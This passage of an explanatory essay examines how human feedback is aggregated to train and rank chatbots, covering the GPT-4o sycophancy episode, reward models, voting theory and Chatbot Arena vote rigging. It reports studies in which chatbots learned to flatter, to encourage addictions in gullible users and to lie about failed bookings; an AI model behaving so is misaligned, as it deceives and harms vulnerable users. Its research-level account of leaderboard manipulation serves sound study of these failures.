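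ChatGPT's raters are probably most like the Chatbot Arena visitors, since both groups are members of the public judging a chatbot they are using. That fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, but the three collections also differ in their questions, instructions and models, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

People may also like flattering chatbots for reasons other than the quality of their advice. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but not significantly more likely to say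 that it had given the most useful advice. Developers can't tell from a thumbs-up whether a user felt understood or found the advice useful.

### Learning which users to exploit

A model can earn more thumbs-ups without flattering everyone. Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that a model can learn to treat most users well and manipulate the few who reward manipulation.

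The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played these users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained Llama on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

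The chatbot worked in four settings. It acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like gambling, drugs or theft, and as a booking agent whose tool always failed with an error users couldn't see. It also advised people who were considering something risky, and answered political questions.

At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds of training, the therapist was encouraging people's addictions and the booking agent was claiming to have made bookings that didn't exist. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked about taking medication from work to sell. The chatbot called the plan "clever" and advised her how to avoid being caught.

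Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapist's clients "gameable", meaning they rated harmful encouragement highly. Notes on each client described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of clients were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

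Like Tay, the chatbot answered each person separately, so it could earn extra reward from the 2% without losing any from the rest. Cobot also learned what each user liked, which protected everyone else from User M's roll calls. Williams and colleagues' chatbot also spared the majority, but it harmed the users whose approval it won. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, and 2% of them would be 10 million people.

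The chatbot could target gameable clients without being told they were gullible. In one follow-up, they differed from the others only in liking red rather than blue, and the chatbot learned to target them even faster. The researchers suggest that describing clients as gullible may have made the model more careful with them at first. In another follow-up, the notes and opening messages were the same for both groups, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which group a client belonged to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable clients and 20% of those with the others, so targeting a vulnerable group can also harm people outside it when the model is unsure who belongs to it.

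Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to stop the therapist's harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. But in the booking setting, the agent stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, which is harder to notice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem too. When 2% of clients were gameable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. Comparing average user ratings wouldn't have revealed it either, because most clients would have noticed no change and the gameable ones would have given higher ratings.

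These experiments show what a model can learn if some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues decided in advance which simulated users would reward it, and they acknowledge that parts of the setup were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. GPT-4o was also much less selective in its flattery than the models in these experiments, which is partly why so many people noticed it.

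*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifier identified conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, ones in which people handed moral judgements over to the AI, and ones in which they handed over personal decisions. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

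The ratings changed when there were signs of actual harm. People who regretted sending messages Claude had written for them gave fewer thumbs-ups than average, but people who had apparently come to believe something false still gave more, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

This is the best evidence so far that real ratings can reward harmful replies, but people choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusual. The data also can't show whether the same people would have preferred a better reply, because they never saw one. The bias doesn't necessarily persist through training, either. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented conversations to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest didn't make harmful ones much more or less common.

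A single ordinary user's ratings can also change how a model behaves for all its users, as Hilel and colleagues found in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025).

### The testers who thought something was off

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares how different versions do with different people. The company looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how people used each version. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the most successful version was known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

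OpenAI also had a small group of specialists talk to each new model before launch, in what it called a "vibe check". This group was the closest thing in the episode to a single operator, because its few members shared an idea of how the model should behave and judged it as a whole. Some of them said the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

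Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said that its testers were more concerned about tone and style and never explicitly flagged sycophancy. The technology news site The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that the team had found the HH version too "sycophantic" and that management had released it to prioritise engagement. If that is right, the company ignored a specific warning about sycophancy.

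Someone who tries dozens of prompts in a row, including some bad ideas, can notice that the model praises all of them, while a user who asks about one business plan can't. This gave the testers an advantage over the crowd that had little to do with expertise. Testers can also explain what bothers them, whereas a thumbs rating records only approval or disapproval. Users gave more useful feedback once they could put it into words, and their complaints helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days.

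OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to add its first tests for sycophancy. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Waiting longer before asking for a rating should catch advice that people come to regret. It would help less with answers that lead people to adopt false beliefs, because the people in Sharma and colleagues' data who had adopted them were still satisfied.

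The company also said it would let users choose among several personalities, so that one default wouldn't have to suit everyone. That would help people who disagree about tone, though anyone who wants flattery could still pick the most flattering option. Some people value flattery. In the online discussions that *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined, about 9.5% expressed serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy, while other users described its validation as a source of emotional support. A small panel could easily overrule users who value this support without hearing from them.

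One correct warning also doesn't show that a panel is generally more reliable than an A/B test. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, or how often they missed a real problem. They may have missed one in the March version that OpenAI restored, which, according to The Decoder, had problems with sycophancy too.

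## Averaging many people's judgements: the Moral Machine and reward models

Outsiders can't check how OpenAI combined the ratings of millions of ChatGPT users, but they can work out what averaging does when people honestly disagree. Some of the clearest work on this is about self-driving cars.

### A driving policy from 1.3 million people

On the Moral Machine, a website built at MIT, visitors choose whom a self-driving car should kill. In each dilemma, the car's brakes have failed and it must sacrifice one of two groups. One group might be a female doctor and a cat crossing on a green light, and the other a car full of passengers, including a girl and two elderly people. A session has 13 dilemmas. The site's creators wanted to study how people make such choices and had nearly 40 million data points when they published their main results, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022).

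Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed letting the answers steer the car. They had 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people. Their method describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls, doctors or dogs would die and whether they were crossing legally. It then fits a preference vector to each person, which is a list of 23 weights, one per number. To score an outcome for that person, it multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The chance that the person chooses outcome *x* over outcome *z* is

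P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(score of *x* − score of *z*)

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when the scores are equal. The method picks the weights that make the person's actual answers most likely, then averages everyone's weights. The car chooses whichever outcome scores highest under the average. The averaging happens in advance because a car about to crash has no time to consult a million models.

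Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, after this step, plurality, the Borda count and most other common voting rules all choose the option with the highest average score. In the first section, three rules gave three different winners from the same 23 ballots. The rules agree here because averaging has already removed the disagreement among voters. The final vote is in effect among copies of one average person who makes random errors, so the decision to average matters more than the choice among these rules.

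In 3,000 test dilemmas, the average vector chose the same option as a Borda count over the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% when there were ten. Averaging therefore loses little information from the individual models, but those models may be inaccurate. People gave about 14 answers each, too few to estimate 23 weights precisely. In simulations with only ten features, models fitted to 30 answers per person found the right winner 84.3% of the time, rising to 92.4% with 100 answers. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to a later project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, where many participants answered as many as 100 questions and the models predicted roughly 90% of their choices. They also question whether a car should consider gender or profession at all.

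*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* raises the more basic problem of how anyone could know whether the option such a system chooses is moral. If there is no correct answer, the jury theorem doesn't apply, and the main question is how the method treats the people who lose.

### What averaging gives a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied averaging in a simplified population of two groups, each made up of people with identical preferences. They asked how often the smaller group gets its way when the two disagree.

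Doubling all the weights in a preference vector changes no choices, so only its direction matters. We can therefore draw each group's preferences as an arrow of length 1 on a flat sheet. If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, two groups whose arrows are 90 degrees apart disagree on 90/180, or half, of the dilemmas.

Suppose the majority's arrow is (1, 0) and the minority, with 30% of the population, has the arrow (0, 1). The average is

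0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3)

The average points 23.2 degrees away from the majority's arrow, since the tangent of that angle is 0.3/0.7. Whenever the average's answer differs from the majority's, it matches the minority's, so the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26%, of the disputes.

When the two arrows are 150 degrees apart, the minority's arrow is (−0.87, 0.5) and the average is (0.44, 0.15). The average is now only 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 18.8/150, or about 12.5%, of the disputes.

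| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they disagree | Disputes that a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

The minority has the least influence when it disagrees most, because the opposing parts of the arrows cancel and most of what remains comes from the majority.

Feffer and colleagues compare these figures with a proportional share, which would be 30%. The minority still does better under averaging than it would under a separate majority vote on each dilemma. It would lose all of those votes, but averaging lets it win the disputes in which the majority has only a slight preference. "Tyranny of the majority" is too strong a description of 26%, but it fits what happens when the groups stop being honest.

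### Exaggerating an arrow

Suppose the majority knows that the minority will report (0, 1). Instead of its true arrow, it reports (0.90, −0.43), which is tilted about 25 degrees away from the minority. The average becomes

0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0)

This points exactly where the majority wanted, so the minority wins no disputes. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can cancel any report by the minority in this way. So if the groups reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither would change its report alone, the majority wins every dispute.

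Sometimes there is no such pair of fixed reports. One exists only if the angle between the groups' true arrows is less than

180° − arcsin(α ÷ (1 − α))

where α is the minority's share. The limit is about 155 degrees for a 30% minority and 125 degrees for a 45% minority. Beyond it, one group or the other always has a reason to change its report.

These results assume that the groups report arrows directly and know a lot about each other. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members wouldn't have to coordinate if each knew the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. That seems optimistic for a crowd of a million, in which one person's exaggeration has almost no effect. Visitors to the Moral Machine also had little reason to exaggerate, because they were only answering a survey. Organised groups would have a reason if a carmaker announced that the answers would control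 real cars.

A random dictatorship, which works like Gibbard's ballot from a hat, would remove the reason to lie and let the minority win 30% of disputes on average. But much would depend on chance. If a single draw settled every dispute, the minority would have a 30% chance of winning them all and a 70% chance of winning none. If there were a new draw for each crash, identical cars in identical situations would do different things.

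Feffer and colleagues also consider taking the median of each weight separately. One person can't gain by lying under this rule either, although a coordinated group can. But if 70% of people share the same weights, every median equals their weight, and the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. The researchers doubt that a better formula can reconcile conflicting values by itself and recommend discussion alongside voting.

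### How a reward model counts votes

Chatbot developers usually pool the comparisons from all their raters and fit one reward model, instead of fitting a vector to each person. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer *a* a reward *r*(*a*) and sets the chance that a rater prefers *a* to *b* at

P(*a* over *b*) = e^*r*(*a*) ÷ (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*))

Equal rewards give 50%, and the chance rises with *a*'s lead. Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

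The model treats disagreement between raters as random error around one shared set of rewards. Even if raters want different things, its rewards still put the answers in a single order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this order matches the Borda count, which here ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win.

If the model predicts fewer wins for an answer than it actually had, raising its reward improves the fit, and if the model predicts too many, lowering the reward does. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate therefore equals its actual one. Since the predicted rate rises with the reward, the answer with the higher actual win rate must have the higher reward.

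The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a model that can assign any reward to each answer. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and must estimate rewards for answers nobody rated, so they follow the Borda count only approximately. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's.

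Suppose 51 raters rank A first, B second and C third, while 49 rank B first, C second and A third. With two points for a first place and one for a second, B scores 51 + 98 = 149, A scores 102 and C scores 49. B gets the highest reward, even though a majority prefers A to B. If we set A's reward at 0, the best fit gives B about 0.71 and C about −0.80.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share the reward model predicts |
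|---|---|---|
| A or B | 51% | 33% |
| A or C | 51% | 69% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model gets all three comparisons wrong, although its predictions give each option the correct average win rate. A wins 51% of its comparisons on average, and the model's predictions of 33% and 69% for A also average 51%. Training a chatbot on these rewards would push it towards B.

A reward model therefore doesn't simply apply majority rule, and in this case that may be better. B is everybody's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 49 people. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers. Critics consider this a bias towards blandness. For a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer, B seems the better choice unless the 51 care much more about getting A than the others care about avoiding it.

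### How a paraphrase can change the winner

However, B wins only because C is an option. Without C, A wins by 51 to 49. All 100 raters rank B and C next to each other, so C could be just a clumsier paraphrase of B.

Under a plurality vote, a duplicate hurts the original, as with the restaurant's two floors. Under the Borda count, a slightly worse duplicate helps the original, because every rater ranks the original above the duplicate, which raises the original's score. This is a serious problem for chatbots, which can phrase one answer in dozens of ways. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions depends partly on how developers sampled and filtered the answers, so the rewards can reflect those choices as well as what people want.

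Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before they fit the reward model. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so A now comes first. However, this method discards the margin of each vote, so a vote of 51 to 49 has the same effect on the reward model as a vote of 100 to 0.

Bradley–Terry training has another problem when the reward must be a weighted sum of an answer's features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues, which shows that the training can then rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. It can also contradict the majority's ranking even when a permitted set of weights would reproduce that ranking.

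According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that reweighting the training objective can fix both failures. But any method that follows the majority on every pair puts A first in the example above, so this remedy loses the compromise answer.

Conitzer and colleagues would prefer that developers choose the aggregation rule deliberately. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several answers to the same prompt, a voting rule combines the rankings, and only the combined ranking goes into training. This requires several people to judge each prompt instead of one. In another proposal, a model predicts how a representative sample of people would rate each answer, and the predicted ratings determine the outcome. That needs fewer human judgements, but if the model mispredicted what a group wants, that group's votes would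 be wrong.

### Exaggerated scores and buried rivals

If raters give scores, the easiest way to cheat is to exaggerate. Suppose five people honestly rate an answer 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The mean is 5.6 and the median is 6. If the last rater says 10 instead of 7, the mean rises to 6.2, closer to that rater's honest score, but the median stays at 6.

As in the first section, taking the median gives raters no reason to lie if each only wants a result close to their own honest score. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly the outvoted raters feel. If three raters score an answer 6 and two score it 0 because they have spotted a dangerous mistake, the median is 6, while the mean is 3.6.

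Raters who compare answers can't give extreme scores, but they can still lie about which answer they prefer. In the example of 100 raters, the 51 who want A could claim to prefer C to B. The Borda scores become 102 for A, 100 for C and 98 for B, so A wins. Voting theorists call this burying a rival. If the other 49 expect this, they can put C first to keep A from winning. C then wins with 149 points, although all 100 raters actually prefer B to C.

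Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the link with the Borda count gives raters such incentives, but they didn't test whether real raters act on them. In this example, the plan works only if at least 48 of the 51 bury B. Paid raters who never see each other's answers would struggle to organise that, so the risk is greater with a public crowd whose members can talk to each other.

### What comparisons don't reveal

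A comparison shows which answer somebody prefers but little about how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% gain ten. Mentioning it gives an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, yet 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out. The researchers call the users' income "hidden context", meaning that it affects the ratings but isn't an input to the reward model.

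They proved that no method that produces a single set of rewards can always rank answers correctly by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The theorem assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer, so a strong preference looks the same as a weak one. The ranking is correct if hidden context acts like ordinary noise that affects all answers in the same way. Hidden context doesn't act that way here, because income affects how people judge the grant much more than how they judge most other advice. Ignoring strength of feeling also has an advantage, because it stops a small group with extreme preferences from dominating.

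The researchers propose a reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each answer. A wide range is a sign that raters disagree. They tried it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which. They tested the reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. One version of the new model did so 13.4% of the time when it scored each answer near the bottom of its range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

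Without this cautious scoring, the same model preferred harmful answers 32.1% of the time. Caution works well when people disagree about safety, but when they just have different tastes, it gives the decision to whoever dislikes an answer most.

### How much average benefit can go missing

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much the missing information can cost. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case. They assume that benefits lie between 0 and 1, that comparisons are unlimited, and that each person chooses between answers with some random error:

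P(person prefers *a* to *b*) = σ(β × (benefit of *a* − benefit of *b*))

People make fewer errors when they care more, so the comparisons now contain some information about strength of feeling. But the comparisons barely distinguish strong preferences from even stronger ones. With a β of 5, somebody chooses a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and caring even more could hardly raise that figure.

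Suppose 10% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. The remaining 90% get 0.044 from each of the other answers and nothing from the special one. Every comparison then comes out at about 50–50. The special answer has an average benefit of 0.1, two and a half times the 0.04 of any other. But if each person makes only one comparison, no method can identify the special answer.

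From examples like this, Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. A standard reward model's distortion can be about β, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) shows, in a closely related model, that it can't be much higher. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum of about β/2. It looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mix, instead of giving each answer a score. With a β of 5, it guarantees about 39% of the best average benefit, while a reward model guarantees about 20%.

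The gap can be much wider in practice, because developers usually keep the trained chatbot close to the original model. Under that restriction, a reward model's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while the limit for Nash learning stays the same. The exponential growth depends on raters comparing a mix of answers very different from the mix the chatbot produces. Developers could avoid this by having raters compare the chatbot's own answers, although Gölz and colleagues leave open how much distortion would remain.

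Nash learning's guarantee also covers only the average. In the example of 100 raters, A wins both its contests, so Nash learning would always output A, which 49 of them ranked last.

### Training that gives raters no reason to lie

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily one rater can distort the result when a method adds up everyone's rewards. In a version of the paper's example, one rater cares only about accuracy and another only about warmth. Answer X scores 0.5 on both, while answer Y scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, X wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, X's total falls to 0.5 and Y wins. The lie raises the first rater's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces the second's from 0.5 to 0.

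Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that any method that always makes honesty the best strategy for raters can deliver as little as 1/*k* of the best average benefit, where *k* is the number of raters. Such a method has to either obey one rater or always choose between the same two answers, and in some cases both approaches are terrible for almost everyone.

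The researchers therefore settle for a method that leaves raters little to gain by lying. It fits a preference vector to each rater and calculates a margin of error around it. It then takes the median of each weight across raters, allowing for those margins, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic result. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the possible gain.

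This works only under strong assumptions. Rewards must be weighted sums of known features, and each rater's comparisons must cover the whole range of things the AI model might do. The model must also be able to change one feature of its answers without affecting the others. This last assumption fails in the example with X and Y, where more accuracy means less warmth, and often in practice, since thorough answers tend to be long.

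Even then, the average benefit can fall short of the best possible by an amount in proportion to

√(*d*/*k*) + *k* × √(*d*/*n*)

More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. Doubling the number of raters without increasing the second term requires four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total. This requirement suits a small paid panel far better than a public crowd in which most people rate one or two answers.

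The first term also relies on the median of the raters' preferences being close to their average. This fails when a population splits 70 to 30 into two groups, with similar preferences within each group, because the median then ignores the minority altogether, as Feffer and colleagues objected.

### Separate models for different people

Much of the difficulty comes from giving everyone the same agent. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups that disagree strongly could each have their own AI system. In the example of 100 raters, 51 would get A and 49 would get B, and nobody would have a reason to lie. Cobot similarly learned each user's tastes separately in LambdaMOO.

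Training a full reward model for every person would take far more ratings than most people give. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a cheaper method called low-rank reward modeling, which learns a few shared reward components from everyone's comparisons and a short list of weights for each rater:

reward for one rater = weight 1 × component 1 + weight 2 × component 2 + …

One rater might give a high weight to a component that favours short answers, and another might give it a negative weight. The developer has to record who made each comparison, which reduces raters' privacy, and a new user has to rate some answers before the system can estimate their weights. A personal model also learns whatever its user rewards, including flattery.

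Separate models can't settle every disagreement. Conitzer and colleagues note that a government may need one system for all its citizens, and that several AI systems with different goals could come into conflict. The Moral Machine's car couldn't have a separate policy for each person either, because the same crash involves both its passengers and the pedestrians in front of it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that such approaches change who votes but don't fix the voting rule. If a group's members still disagree, a paraphrase can change their winner as well.

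A developer who has learned separate rewards but needs a single policy must combine them, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that only a weighted sum works reliably. Comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards, so adding five points to all of one person's rewards fits that person's choices equally well.

Suppose one person's rewards are 3 for X and 1 for Y, and another's are 0 for X and 1 for Y. A developer who wants to protect whoever is worse off would choose Y, since the lowest reward is 1 for Y and 0 for X. If we add five points to both of the second person's rewards, nobody's preferences change, but the lowest reward is now 3 for X and 1 for Y, so the developer would choose X. The sum of the rewards is higher for X in both cases. But a weighted sum is the kind of rule that let one rater win by pretending to dislike warmth.

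## Rigged votes on a public leaderboard: Chatbot Arena

Reward models usually learn from raters a developer has recruited, but on the website Chatbot Arena anyone can vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed AI models and picks the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it ranks models by the results of these "battles". Researchers at Berkeley started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena.

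The votes steer models indirectly. A high rank brings publicity and customers, so developers have a reason to train models that Arena's voters like and to choose between versions by their scores.

Meta did this with Llama 4 in April 2025, when a version called Maverick reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the released version. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that Maverick's replies were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version came 32nd, according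 to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta had tuned a model to the voters' taste and then released a different one, which did not require anyone to cast a false vote.

Developers can also train on the site's data. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tests. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that an AI model, not people, judges ArenaHard. So the experiment shows that a model can learn to suit the site's prompts, but not how many places it would gain on the leaderboard, where people vote.

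### How votes become a score

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model, the standard method for reward models, to all the votes, and rescales the results so that

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the battles between them. The fit accounts for opponents' strength, so beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one. Each model's score therefore depends on its opponents' scores, which depend in turn on the scores of their own opponents.

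*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the top ten text models in early September 2026 within about 15 points of one another. With a gap that small, the first model would beat the tenth only 52% of the time, so a small change in the votes can reorder the whole group.

### Guessing which model wrote a reply

Arena hides the models' names so that people judge the reply rather than the brand. This also makes rigging harder, since someone who wants to promote a model first has to recognise it.

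Models are fairly easy to recognise, however, because each has its own typical wording. Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested this on 22 models in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). Given suitable prompts, a simple program that counted the words in each reply could tell most of the models from the others with more than 95% accuracy. Asking a model who it was also worked, but Arena already discards votes from battles in which a reply reveals the model's name.

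The test was easier than the real task, because the target model had written half of the replies. In a ranking of 129 models, a given model appears in only about 1.6% of battles. Over 1,000 battles, a detector that is wrong 5% of the time would correctly flag the target about 15 times and wrongly flag other models nearly 100 times. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a test in which the target wrote a quarter of the replies. Its method's top picks for the target's replies were right more than 80% of the time for most models with public weights, but only 40–50% of the time for commercial ones.

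### How many false votes it takes

Three studies estimated how far false votes could move a model in the ranking. All three simulated this by adding false votes to records of real votes, and none changed the live ranking.

Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model appears. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that voting in the other battles works better, because all the scores are linked. A false vote can lower a close rival's score, or raise the score of a model that the target has often beaten, which makes those earlier wins count for more. Fleisig and colleagues tested a similar strategy on a smaller set of votes.

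| Study | Real votes in the record | Battles in which the attacker votes | Attacker's effort | Rise in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | Only those with the target | 322 votes, from 18,000 battles seen | 5th to 4th |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | Only those with the target | 3,127 votes, from 206,000 battles seen | 5th to 1st |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | Only those with the target | 381 votes, from 24,000 battles seen | 129th to 125th |
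| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | Only those with the target | 20,000 battles seen | About 4 places |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | Any | 20,000 battles seen | About 10 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Any | Up to 10,000 votes | Up to 20 places |

Rigging is harder than it looks from the few hundred votes in some rows. An attacker who waits for one particular model to appear has to go through roughly 60 battles for each useful vote, and the site can notice someone who views thousands of battles.

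Min and colleagues' rise of ten places also assumes that the attacker always knows which models are competing. In a more realistic simulation, a program had to guess the identities of 25 models, and the average rise was three to five places. Adding another 100,000 honest votes reduced the rise by only about one place.

In Fleisig and colleagues' simulations, the number of false votes needed grew in proportion to the number of real ones. The 10,000 false votes that produced the largest rises made up about a tenth of their data. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, and a tenth of that is over half a million. A rise of 20 places there seems far-fetched, but Arena's coding and search rankings have only about as many votes as the simulations used.

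### Honest votes on chosen prompts

People can also promote a model while voting truthfully, by choosing prompts that suit it. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, they can write all their prompts in Hungarian and vote for whichever reply they prefer. The model will win more often than it would on a normal mix of prompts.

To simulate this, Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 battles in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and a small Llama model went from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Sorting prompts by traits such as creativity or maths instead of language raised models by up to 14 places and would be harder to spot.

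These figures probably overstate the effect. The added battles were copies of existing ones, and a language could qualify with as few as 20. A model that had won most of its 20 Croatian battles by luck would keep that win rate across thousands of copies, but would lose it if people wrote new prompts. The models that rose most tended to have few battles in the chosen language, which suggests luck played a part.

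Checks for false votes can't stop this, because the votes are real preferences. Manipulation also has no clear boundary with ordinary use, since Hungarians who write in Hungarian give Arena useful information. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. That would limit the effect of a large number of Hungarian prompts, but a few dozen votes in a rarely used language could then count as much as thousands in English.

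### Entering many models and keeping the best

Developers can also influence the ranking through the models they enter. Bradley–Terry scores have the same weakness that lets a clumsy paraphrase change a reward model's winner. If a developer adds copies of a weaker model that its own model beats especially often, its own model gains on rivals. For each model they tested, Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of whichever model helped it most. Most models rose by one to seven places, but one rose from 19th to 4th. Combining copies with chosen prompts increased the largest rise to 45 places. Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models cut the largest rise from copies alone from 15 places to 8, but hardly changed the average rise.

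More commonly, developers test several versions privately and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before Llama 4's release, and found none from academic labs. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

The highest of many scores is partly luck. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, and each score has a 95% margin of error of 20 points either way. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high.

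Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site with two copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

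LMArena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, but a developer can still exploit chance differences by keeping the higher score.

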